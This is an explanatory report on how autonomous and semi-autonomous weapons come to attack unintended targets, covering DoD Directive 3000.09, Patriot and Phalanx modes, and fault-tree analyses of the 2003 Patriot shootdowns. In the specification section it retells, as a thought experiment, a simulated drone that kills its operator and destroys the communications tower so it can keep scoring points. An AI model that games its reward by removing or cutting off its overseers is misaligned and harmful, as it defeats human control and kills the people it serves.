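# Unintended engagements by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons: how likely they are, what they cost, and how both are reduced

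## Which weapons choose targets, and what people still decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The best-documented examples defend ships and bases against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. With other weapons, a person picks the target and software steers the weapon into it. Both kinds sometimes hit people or objects that nobody meant to attack, which the US military calls an unintended engagement. In 2003, for instance, American Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

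How likely an unintended engagement is, and how much damage it does, depends partly on which decisions the machine makes and which ones people keep. The terms usually used to describe this division come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, a policy first issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that states have not agreed on an international definition, so other governments may define the terms differently.

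### The steps of an engagement

An attack on a single target has roughly seven steps. A sensor detects an object, then tracks its position and speed. Identification means determining what the object is and which side it belongs to, and selection means deciding to attack it. The weapon then fires, the munition is guided to the target, and a person or machine assesses whether the target is still a threat.

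Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first deployed in 1980, can perform almost the whole engagement sequence by itself. It is a ship's last defence against anti-ship missiles that have got past the outer layers. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact sheet says the gun autonomously performs functions including search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, and the Department of Defense's older *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* adds cease-fire. In automatic operation, the crew allows the gun to fire by itself, and nobody then has to approve each target. Once it starts firing, the crew has little time to reconsider, because at 4,500 rounds a minute the gun empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds of continuous fire. The current version, Block 1B, also has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the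 gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, leaves more to the crew's choice of settings. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the radar detects and tracks objects, a computer in the control station processes the tracks, and each track is labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. Once a track is labelled hostile, the battery may engage it, and the computer sends the launch command. Commands from the ground guide the missile close to the target. The missile's seeker then picks up the target while the radar illuminates it.

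Whether the Patriot system or its operator orders a launch depends on the mode. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes programs that classify tracks as hostile and set the order in which to engage them. In automatic mode, the system carries out each engagement unless the operator overrides it. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for the operator's command. A psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), judged the semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than the older Hawk system, and the automatic mode a significant jump.

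A second setting controls identification, which another U.S. Army manual describes as either automatic or manual. A crew can therefore decide whether to fire but base that decision on the computer's label of "hostile." In that case a person formally chooses the target, but may only be agreeing with the computer's classification.

With a missile that locks on after launch, people first use other sensors to find, identify and select a target, such as a warship. The missile then flies towards the warship's expected position, switches on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker finds inside its "acquisition basket", the area it can search at that moment. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warship sails at 30 knots and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive. The warship could by then be anywhere within five nautical miles of where it was at launch, a circle of nearly 80 square nautical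 miles. If a ferry in that circle resembles a warship closely enough, the seeker may lock on to the ferry. The directive addresses this risk through tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the basket when the seeker activates, which leaves open the possibility that other objects are there too.

Operators of drones with automatic terminal guidance hand over control even later. Most drones need a continuous radio link to a pilot, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the tether, and jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. Terminal guidance steers the drone through the last part of its flight without the link, but the operator can't call off the attack once the link is lost. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could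 pursue a selected target after losing the link, though operators flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, prioritize targets by computer vision and detonate on impact.

| Step | Phalanx in automatic operation | Patriot | Lock-on-after-launch missile | Drone with terminal guidance |
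|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | People, with other sensors | Operator, on video |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Seeker, after lock-on | Software, once the operator has marked the target |
| Identify | Machine; operators can check on Block 1B | Machine or crew, by setting | People, before launch | Operator, sometimes with software |
| Select | Machine | Machine or crew, by setting | People, before launch | Operator |
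| Fire | Machine | Machine or crew, by setting | People | Operator |
| Guide | No guidance (shells) | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Machine | Radar and crew | People, afterwards | People, afterwards |

### Identification and permission

Air defence crews rely on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an interrogator sends a coded challenge and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft returns the correct coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not by itself establish that it is an enemy. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with out-of-date codes, or the aircraft may be a neutral one that never had the codes.

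The rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom a unit may use force, determine what a crew may do about a silent aircraft. A strict rule allows fire only at aircraft the crew has positively identified as hostile, while a permissive rule allows fire at anything the crew has not identified as friendly. With the same radar and software, a crew may therefore fire at the silent aircraft under the permissive rule but not under the strict one. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement and the law of war. A machine that fires by itself can apply rules of engagement only as far as someone has translated them into settings.

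### Three categories of weapon

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by what the operator does. How advanced the technology is hardly matters, as the Congressional Research Service stresses.

- An **autonomous weapon system** can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People also call this "human out of the loop".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and stop engagements, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The common label is "human on the loop".
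- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one whose intended use is to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected ("human in the loop"). It may still detect, track, identify and prioritize by itself, and even time the shot, as long as the operator keeps the decision about what to attack.

Under these definitions, the Patriot battery counts as operator-supervised when its crew sets it to automatic mode and as semi-autonomous when they set it to semi-automatic mode. The lock-on-after-launch missile is the directive's own example of a semi-autonomous weapon, and a drone that dives by itself on a target its pilot picked is also semi-autonomous.

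Orders, like a switch, can limit a weapon to semi-autonomous use. The Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, can reportedly recognize and track targets and fly an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the Altius is potentially autonomous but is operated in practice as a semi-autonomous weapon. This matters for safety because a commander can change a procedure much faster than an engineer can redesign a weapon. The directive's approval rules therefore treat a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

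The semi-autonomous category also depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who selects a particular formation has judged a set of objects at a known place and time. Approving a type only approves a description, and the weapon may attack whatever its sensors match to it, including objects that nobody has looked at.

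The boundary is less clear than the examples suggest. Just Security gives the hypothetical case of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose or are now choosing their own targets by type. The directive sets no limit on how far a group may disperse, or how old the sighting may be, before the commander's selection no longer applies.

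Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and tells drones what to strike may choose targets before any munition moves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should itself count as a weapon system. The proposal has merit because a system meets the definition of semi-autonomous if an operator approves targets from a machine's list, no matter how little time the operator has to judge them.

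### What armed forces field now

Official documents confirm that air and missile defence systems such as Phalanx and Patriot can select targets automatically. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, 18 countries operate Patriot. The official documents do not show how often crews use the automatic settings.

The clearest example of an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that waits or searches over an area before it attacks). Since the early 1990s, Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, since "any enemy radar that transmits" is a type of target rather than a specific one.

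Many claims about newer autonomous weapons concern the war in Ukraine. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, but a typical strike involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine, but it is much less certain that any drone selects targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself. *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent about this. It says in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that the V2U has come closest, but in another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Reports of the V2U's autonomy are best treated as plausible but unconfirmed,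 because confirming them would require evidence from an actual attack that no operator had picked the target.

A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts took this to mean that the drone was fully autonomous, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. The missing link does not settle the question, because a drone can lose its link after a person has chosen the target.

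Public records describe more American plans for such weapons than actual weapons. The Congressional Research Service reported that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but that as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed developing any. In June a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This statement is consistent with the decades-old automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot if it refers only to recent AI. It would be wrong about American weapons as a whole, because the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. The same report disclosed that targeting doctrine revised in April describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor.

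Development is moving in that direction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for automatic target identification, and found several still at an early stage. Under guidance from October 2026, the Army aims to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

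The definitions may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the reference.

### Probability and consequences

One of the directive's stated purposes is to minimize the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Probability is how often a weapon attacks a non-target, meaning any person or object within its reach that the commander does not want attacked. Consequences are how much harm such an attack causes.

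Comparing the safety of two weapons requires both the probability of an unintended engagement and its consequences. In a hypothetical example, one weapon attacks a non-target in 1 of every 1,000 engagements, and each error destroys one vehicle. A second weapon errs in only 1 of every 10,000, but its fault persists, and it destroys 50 vehicles before anyone stops it. Multiplying probability by consequence gives the expected loss per engagement, which is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 vehicles for the first weapon and 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 for the second. A test that counted only errors would rank the second weapon as safer, even though its expected loss is five times as high.

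The likelihood and the consequences of unintended engagements also have different remedies. A better IFF system makes a wrong shot less likely but doesn't reduce the damage once the missile has hit. A smaller magazine, or an operator able to halt the weapon, may leave the chance of the first wrong shot unchanged but reduce the number that follow. The Department of Defense uses "minimize" to mean reducing both likelihood and consequences to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The directive expressly says that the term does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

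## What counts as an unintended engagement

Measuring how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing requires a rule for deciding which attacks were wrong. The US military's rule is the definition of "unintended engagement" in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department published the definition in 2012 and changed two phrases in 2023, so the two versions cover slightly different events.

### The 2012 and 2023 definitions

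| Element | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The force | "resulting in damage to" | "against" |
| The victims | Persons or objects | Persons or objects |
| Whose intention counts | "human operators" | "commanders or operators" |
| Collateral damage | Counts if it goes beyond the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent | The same |

Under the 2012 wording, an attack counted only if it did damage, so a missile fired at an airliner didn't count if it missed. Since 2023 it counts, because firing it was still a use of force against the airliner. This helps anyone estimating probabilities, since a near miss involves the same identification error as a hit. If a weapon fires at the wrong object ten times and hits seven times, there are seven unintended engagements under the old wording and ten under the new, which is the number of times the weapon or its crew chose wrongly.

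The other change is that the definition now considers the intent of commanders, who set the mission, as well as operators, who work the weapon. In 2012 the commander's intent mattered only for collateral damage. The definition no longer includes the word "human", but the directive still defines an operator as a person (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*), so one machine cannot supply the intent for another.

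The department also redefined "target selection", which used to mean the "determination" that a target is to be engaged and now means the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination sounds like a decision, whereas an identification could be a label that software attaches to a radar track. The new wording blurs the difference between a crew mistaking an airliner for a fighter and a crew recognizing the airliner but wrongly deciding to fire.

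### The objection to "against"

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, objected to the new wording soon after the directive came out. It argued that the department seemed to have narrowed the definition from any unintended harm to attacks on unintended targets. On this reading, the department would still try to avoid weapons that target civilians, but not weapons that harm them by damaging civilian infrastructure. For example, if a drone destroyed the right vehicle but the blast cut the power line to a hospital, the harm to patients would not count as an unintended engagement, because the drone used force against the vehicle and not against them.

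At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official said the department wanted to broaden the term "unintended engagement", not narrow it, to cover "anything that is targeted, that wasn't designed to be targeted". Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the reissued directive was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. These statements are evidence of what the drafters wanted, but they do not bind the officials who later apply the definition.

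The best reply to Human Rights Watch is that both versions of the definition also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The passages that Human Rights Watch quotes stop just before that clause. Collateral damage is acceptable only if it is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The severed power line therefore counts as an unintended engagement if the harm is inconsistent with any of these, even though nobody aimed at the line.

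The objection is partly right. Under the 2012 definition, any damage to something operators had not meant to target counted, whereas collateral damage now counts only if someone judges it unacceptable. The directive does not define collateral damage, so it is unclear whether the term includes later effects, such as the deaths of patients after the power fails. But the 2012 wording, taken literally, made every broken window beside a lawful target an unintended engagement, which left the collateral damage clause redundant. The 2023 version is a better basis for counting wrong attacks, but counting all civilian harm requires a separate measure.

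### Events that resemble unintended engagements

In an accidental discharge, a weapon fires although nobody decided to fire it and no software selected a target. A technician might, for example, close the wrong circuit during maintenance. If the shell lands in empty sea, no engagement has taken place. If it sinks a fishing boat, the 2012 wording plainly applies, because the boat was damaged. It is more debatable whether the shell was force "against" the boat, as the newer wording requires, so the 2012 wording handles this case better.

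Expected collateral damage is not an unintended engagement if the commander considered it beforehand and the law of war permits it. For example, a commander who approves a strike on an ammunition truck may expect the blast to wreck the shed beside it. The law permits this if the expected harm to civilians and their property is not excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. Wrecking the shed could still be an unintended engagement if the commander had ordered the crew to spare it, because a commander's intent can be stricter than the law.

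Friendly fire is defined by whom a weapon hits. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were both friendly fire and unintended engagements, but a mistaken attack on a civilian airliner is only an unintended engagement. A safety record that covered only friendly fire would therefore leave out harm to civilians. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update of the directive risks both friendly fire and civilian harm.

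A missed engagement is the opposite error, in which a weapon doesn't fire at something it should attack. It can lead to more deaths than a wrong shot, for example when Phalanx does not fire at an incoming missile. It may well be a failure in the directive's sense, but it is not an unintended engagement, because the weapon used no force. The two errors need to be counted separately, since a crew can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. For example, switching off a Phalanx gun keeps it from shooting down friendly aircraft but also from stopping missiles.

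Finally, an attack can be both unlawful and intended. If a commander orders a strike on a crowded market and the drone hits the market, the commander has committed a crime, but the weapon did what its users wanted. An unintended attack may also be lawful. For example, a drone might destroy an enemy truck that the commander wanted to spare because scouts were following it to a headquarters. A low rate of unintended engagements therefore does not show that an army obeys the law.

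### Whose intention counts

Commanders and operators usually want the same thing, but the definition has no rule for cases in which they don't. Suppose an operator deliberately attacks a convoy that a commander has put off limits. The attack counts as unintended if "commanders or operators did not intend" means that at least one of them did not intend it, but not if it means that neither did.

Other parts of the directive support counting an attack that the operator intended but the commander forbade. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and it also refers to both sets of intentions when it addresses risks to non-targets. A forbidden attack can hardly meet that standard. For a safety engineer, though, a disobedient operator is a different problem from a faulty weapon, so a statistic that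 combines the two will be misleading.

The definition does not mention the programmer. A programmer may have written software to attack any vehicle with a long gun barrel, while the commander wanted to hit only the artillery that was shelling a particular town. If the munition destroys a tank parked elsewhere, the engagement is unintended because it does not fit the commander's intention, even though it fits the programmer's. The Pentagon official's phrase about things that were not "designed to be targeted" suggests that the designers' intention is what matters. The directive's wording is the safer guide, because designers may finish their work years before anyone knows the mission.

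An engagement can be unintended even if an enemy meant it to happen. Gallego warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents, so that allies would restrict American access to bases and airspace. Such incidents would count as unintended engagements because the American commander would not have intended them.

A commander's intention is harder to establish when the order is broad. A commander who launches a Harpy against any enemy radar that transmits has no particular radar in mind. If the Harpy dives on a civilian airport's radar, the order arguably covered it, but many commanders would never have given the order had they known. One workable test is whether the commander would still have approved the attack knowing what the object was. After a bad outcome, though, every commander has a reason to answer no, so target descriptions and exclusions that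 the commander wrote before launch are much better evidence.

The same difficulty arises with the tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. If the swarm then attacks tanks in a way that violates the law of armed conflict, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target bears command responsibility. Finding that the engagement was unintended would not settle that question, because people can be held responsible for results they did not want.

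### Three test cases

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. One could argue that the engagement was intended, because they hit the object on their radar that they meant to hit.

The argument fails because what people intend depends on what they think they are doing. The crew intended to shoot down an attacking fighter, but there was no fighter, and nobody on the ship intended to target an airliner. The directive also supports this reading, since it includes human error among the causes of failure. If aiming at an object were enough to make an attack intended, a crew's mistake about what the object was could never produce an unintended engagement, and much friendly fire would not count as unintended.

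The mistake happened without an equipment failure. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had tracked the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Counting such cases as unintended engagements has a drawback, because the same reasoning covers a pilot who bombs a school that an outdated map labels as a barracks. A safer weapon would not have prevented that error, which came from faulty intelligence.

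Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 is easier to classify because the missile crew did not intend to attack an airliner. On 4 October 2001, during a Ukrainian air defence exercise, the crew fired an S-200 missile at a target drone. Investigators concluded that the missile hit the airliner, a Tu-154 flying over the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. All 78 people aboard died. The American definition covers only US military operations, so it applies here by analogy.

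The case also helps to show that "against" in the 2023 definition must describe where the weapon directed its force, whether a person or a seeker set the direction. A missile that homes on an airliner instead of its assigned target is a very clear example of an unintended engagement. If "against" required a person to have aimed at the victim, the definition would exclude Flight 1812, because nobody aimed at it.

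The hardest case to classify is one in which the weapon works as designed. A hypothetical loitering munition attacks any tracked vehicle within a ten-kilometre square that carries a tube more than four metres long. Its designers thought about tanks, self-propelled guns and lorries, but not drilling rigs. The munition finds a tracked drilling rig travelling with its mast lowered. The rig meets every criterion, so the munition destroys it. This engagement is unintended because the commander wanted to destroy enemy armour, not a drilling rig.

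The engagement is also a failure, although nothing broke. The department's definition of failure includes an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and the munition performed as designed but not as intended. The answer might change if the designers had warned the commander that the criteria would also match construction machinery. A commander who launched anyway would have knowingly accepted that risk. The case would then be closer to collateral damage, and the question would be whether the law and the rules of engagement allowed the risk.

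### Malfunction and wrong specification

The drilling rig is an example of a wrong specification. A specification is the written or coded statement of what a weapon should do, and it is wrong if the weapon can follow it exactly and still do something its users never wanted. A malfunction is a departure from the specification. It would have been a malfunction if a damaged sensor had reported tracks on a wheeled bus and the munition had attacked the bus.

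At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a story, since widely repeated, about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missile sites. The drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalized it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, or of how likely one is to do so.

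The reasoning in the story is still sound. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites, and the operator forbids four of the attacks.

- If the drone obeys, it earns 60 points.
- If it kills the operator first, it can attack all ten sites and earns 100 points, because the scoring attaches no cost to the operator's death.
- If the programmers add a penalty of 50 points for killing the operator, that plan earns only 50, which is worse than obeying. Destroying the tower still earns 100.

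A drone that picks the plan with the most points always follows its specification. The programmers wanted it to destroy only the sites that the operator approved, but they gave it points for destroying any site. Giving points only for approved sites would remove the incentive to kill the operator in this example, since a dead operator cannot approve anything.

Real accidents can be harder to classify. The S-200 missile homes in on ground-radar energy reflected by aircraft, including airliners. If the S-200 that hit Flight 1812 homed as its designers intended, the error was in the procedures that let a crew fire while an airliner was within range.

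Malfunctions and wrong specifications need different remedies. Engineers can find a malfunction by comparing a weapon's behaviour with its specification, and they can often guard against one with a spare part or a second sensor. If the specification is wrong, that comparison won't reveal the error, and a second copy of the same software will repeat it. Someone has to compare the specification itself with what commanders want, including in situations it doesn't cover.

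The 2023 directive adds a check of this kind for autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before formal development, reviewers must verify that the design and planned use, including the weapon's logic for selecting targets, account for risks to non-targets. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this an important addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack unintended targets. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use. This requirement limits repeated errors, but it would not prevent the first mistaken attack on a drilling rig.

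## How failures turn into engagements

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Because the definition includes perceived losses, it also counts as a failure when a crew wrongly believes that its radar has stopped working.

Directive 3000.09 lists causes ranging from human error to enemy tampering in the industrial supply chain, and says there may be others. Wrong or outdated data is one that the list omits. The causes fall into eight groups. Every example except the one for enemy action comes from a real accident.

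| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault | An aircraft's IFF transponder loses power |
| Software fault | A timing error makes the tracking of an incoming missile less precise |
| Wrong or outdated data | A battery has no codes for one type of IFF |
| Lost communications | A battery has no data link to its headquarters |
| Poor interface | A display gives an aircraft's altitude but not whether it is climbing |
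| Human error | An officer gives an order without realizing that it will trigger a launch |
| Enemy action | A decoy imitates a tank |
| Unforeseen situation | Two working radars together produce a track of a missile that does not exist |

An accident often fits several groups, and the choice of group affects the remedy. In the Vincennes case, investigators mainly blamed human error for the crew's report that the airliner was descending. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the mistake to the design of the ship's combat system, Aegis. Its display did not show changes in altitude, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. An engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued for an altitude-change indicator in the 1970s. Better training is the remedy for a crew error, but even a well-trained crew may repeat the mistake if the display was at fault.

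### From a fault to a shot

A weapon system's internal picture is its record of what is around it: where each object is, how it is moving and what it appears to be. A fault usually leads to an unintended engagement by making this picture wrong, in five steps:

1. The fault corrupts something that the system measures, receives or calculates.
2. The internal picture, or the crew's understanding of it, becomes wrong.
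3. The wrong picture meets the conditions for firing.
4. A weapon is ready, and neither a person nor a safeguard stops the launch.
5. The munition reaches a person or object that the commander did not want attacked.

Most faults never get through all five steps. Many prevent the weapon from firing or make it miss. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting.

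Other faults produce false information that a person or the system corrects before a weapon fires. According to an account reposted by the AI Incident Database, Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 saw tracks of incoming ballistic missiles that were actually friendly aircraft or nothing at all, and the system sometimes corrected itself. A witness described a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!"

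Even a correct hostile label does not always lead to a launch. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the units expected the missiles to land.

With enough opportunities, though, some faults will lead to engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 2003 invasion and about 60 Patriot fire units. It estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, and each carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong shot, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, which is how many occurred.

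The same two shootdowns look much less rare when compared with the number of times Patriot fired, since they were two of only 11 engagements, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). After the shootdowns, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot operators.

### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them as the Tornado began its descent. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions. The Tornado did not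 reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

The label was crucial because of the battery's task. Patriot units had no assigned air defence role in the war, according to the Defense Science Board. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado would have fallen outside that task if the system had labelled it an aircraft, even an unidentified one. Once the system labelled it a missile, the self-defence rules allowed the crew to fire.

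The Patriot computer classifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to match a Tornado descending to land. Because the missing reply had already contributed to the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile, anyone who treated it as confirmation of that classification would have counted the same evidence twice.

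Coalition aircraft used an encrypted type of IFF called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the flight, and the navigator checked the switches in the air, but some power failures might give no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any interrogation during the mission.

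The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and little information besides the symbol and the lack of a reply. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that it was working separately from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognize the Tornado. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms.

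The published findings do not make clear whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The ministry says the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic", and a crew in automatic mode still has to decide whether to let a launch go ahead.

### The Tornado case as a fault tree

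A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the conditions that produced it. At each branch, the analyst records whether the accident needed all of the conditions below it or just one. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) identifies three hazards in the Tornado case: the aircraft was within range, nobody correctly identified it as friendly, and the battery engaged it. The tree below combines these hazards with the inquiry's findings.

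A Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado. This needed **all** of the following:

- The Tornado flew within range of the battery, on a route whose planners had not allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries.
- The system labelled it an anti-radiation missile. This needed **both**:
  - a flight profile that met the broad criteria; and
  - no valid IFF reply, which in turn needed **both**:
    - no Mode 4 reply, because of the fault in the Tornado; and
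    - no usable Mode 1 reply, because **either** the battery lacked the codes **or** the fault had silenced Mode 1 as well.
- The battery fired on the strength of the label. This needed **all** of the following:
  - rules of engagement that allowed it;
  - no outside information that identified the Tornado as friendly; and
  - a launch before the Tornado's flight path changed enough for the system to reclassify it.

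Removing any condition that the accident needed would have broken the chain. It is less certain which practical changes would have removed one.

| Single change | Would it have broken the chain? |
|---|---|
| **A working Mode 4 reply** | **Yes, according to the inquiry** |
| Narrower missile criteria | Yes, if they had excluded the Tornado's descent |
| Rules requiring a second source of identification | Yes, if the crew had held fire without one |
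| A delay before firing | Probably, because the system would probably have reclassified the track |
| Access to the wider air picture | More likely than not, in the inquiry's view |
| Mode 1 codes in the battery | Only if the Tornado's transponder could still answer in that mode |
| A route planned around Patriot batteries | Possibly |
| A cockpit warning that IFF had failed | Possibly, although the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading |

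A working Mode 4 reply is the only change that the inquiry said would definitely have prevented the engagement. But repairing a transponder would protect only that aircraft, and the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises. Narrower criteria or a second source of identification may be a better remedy, because either would also protect other aircraft whose IFF fails.

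McCarthy, following the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that chains of events and fault trees explain such accidents badly, partly because a system can be dangerous even when its parts are reliable. In the Tornado case, the battery's Mode 4 equipment and its missile worked, the computer applied its criteria, and the crew followed the rules of engagement. The inquiry found only one piece of equipment to be faulty, the Tornado's IFF.

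McCarthy also objects that calculations based on fault trees usually treat the initial faults as independent. Suppose two ways of identifying an aircraft each fail once in 100 encounters. If the failures are independent, both methods fail in the same encounter once in 10,000. But if a missing communications kit causes every failure, both fail once in 100. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several safeguards at once. In Kuwait, the missing equipment cut the crew off from the wider air picture and, the inquiry believed, may have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

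These criticisms apply more to the probabilities that analysts calculate from a tree than to the tree itself. An analyst who knows about a shared cause can add it as a condition, and the Tornado tree still shows where a change would have helped. Its weakness is that investigators listed the conditions after the accident, whereas someone would have had to anticipate them before the war.

### The US Navy F/A-18

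After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted each target checked again before a launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier and flying near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired without another command.

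The ballistic missile did not exist, and Hawley attributes its track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile. The seeker found an F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

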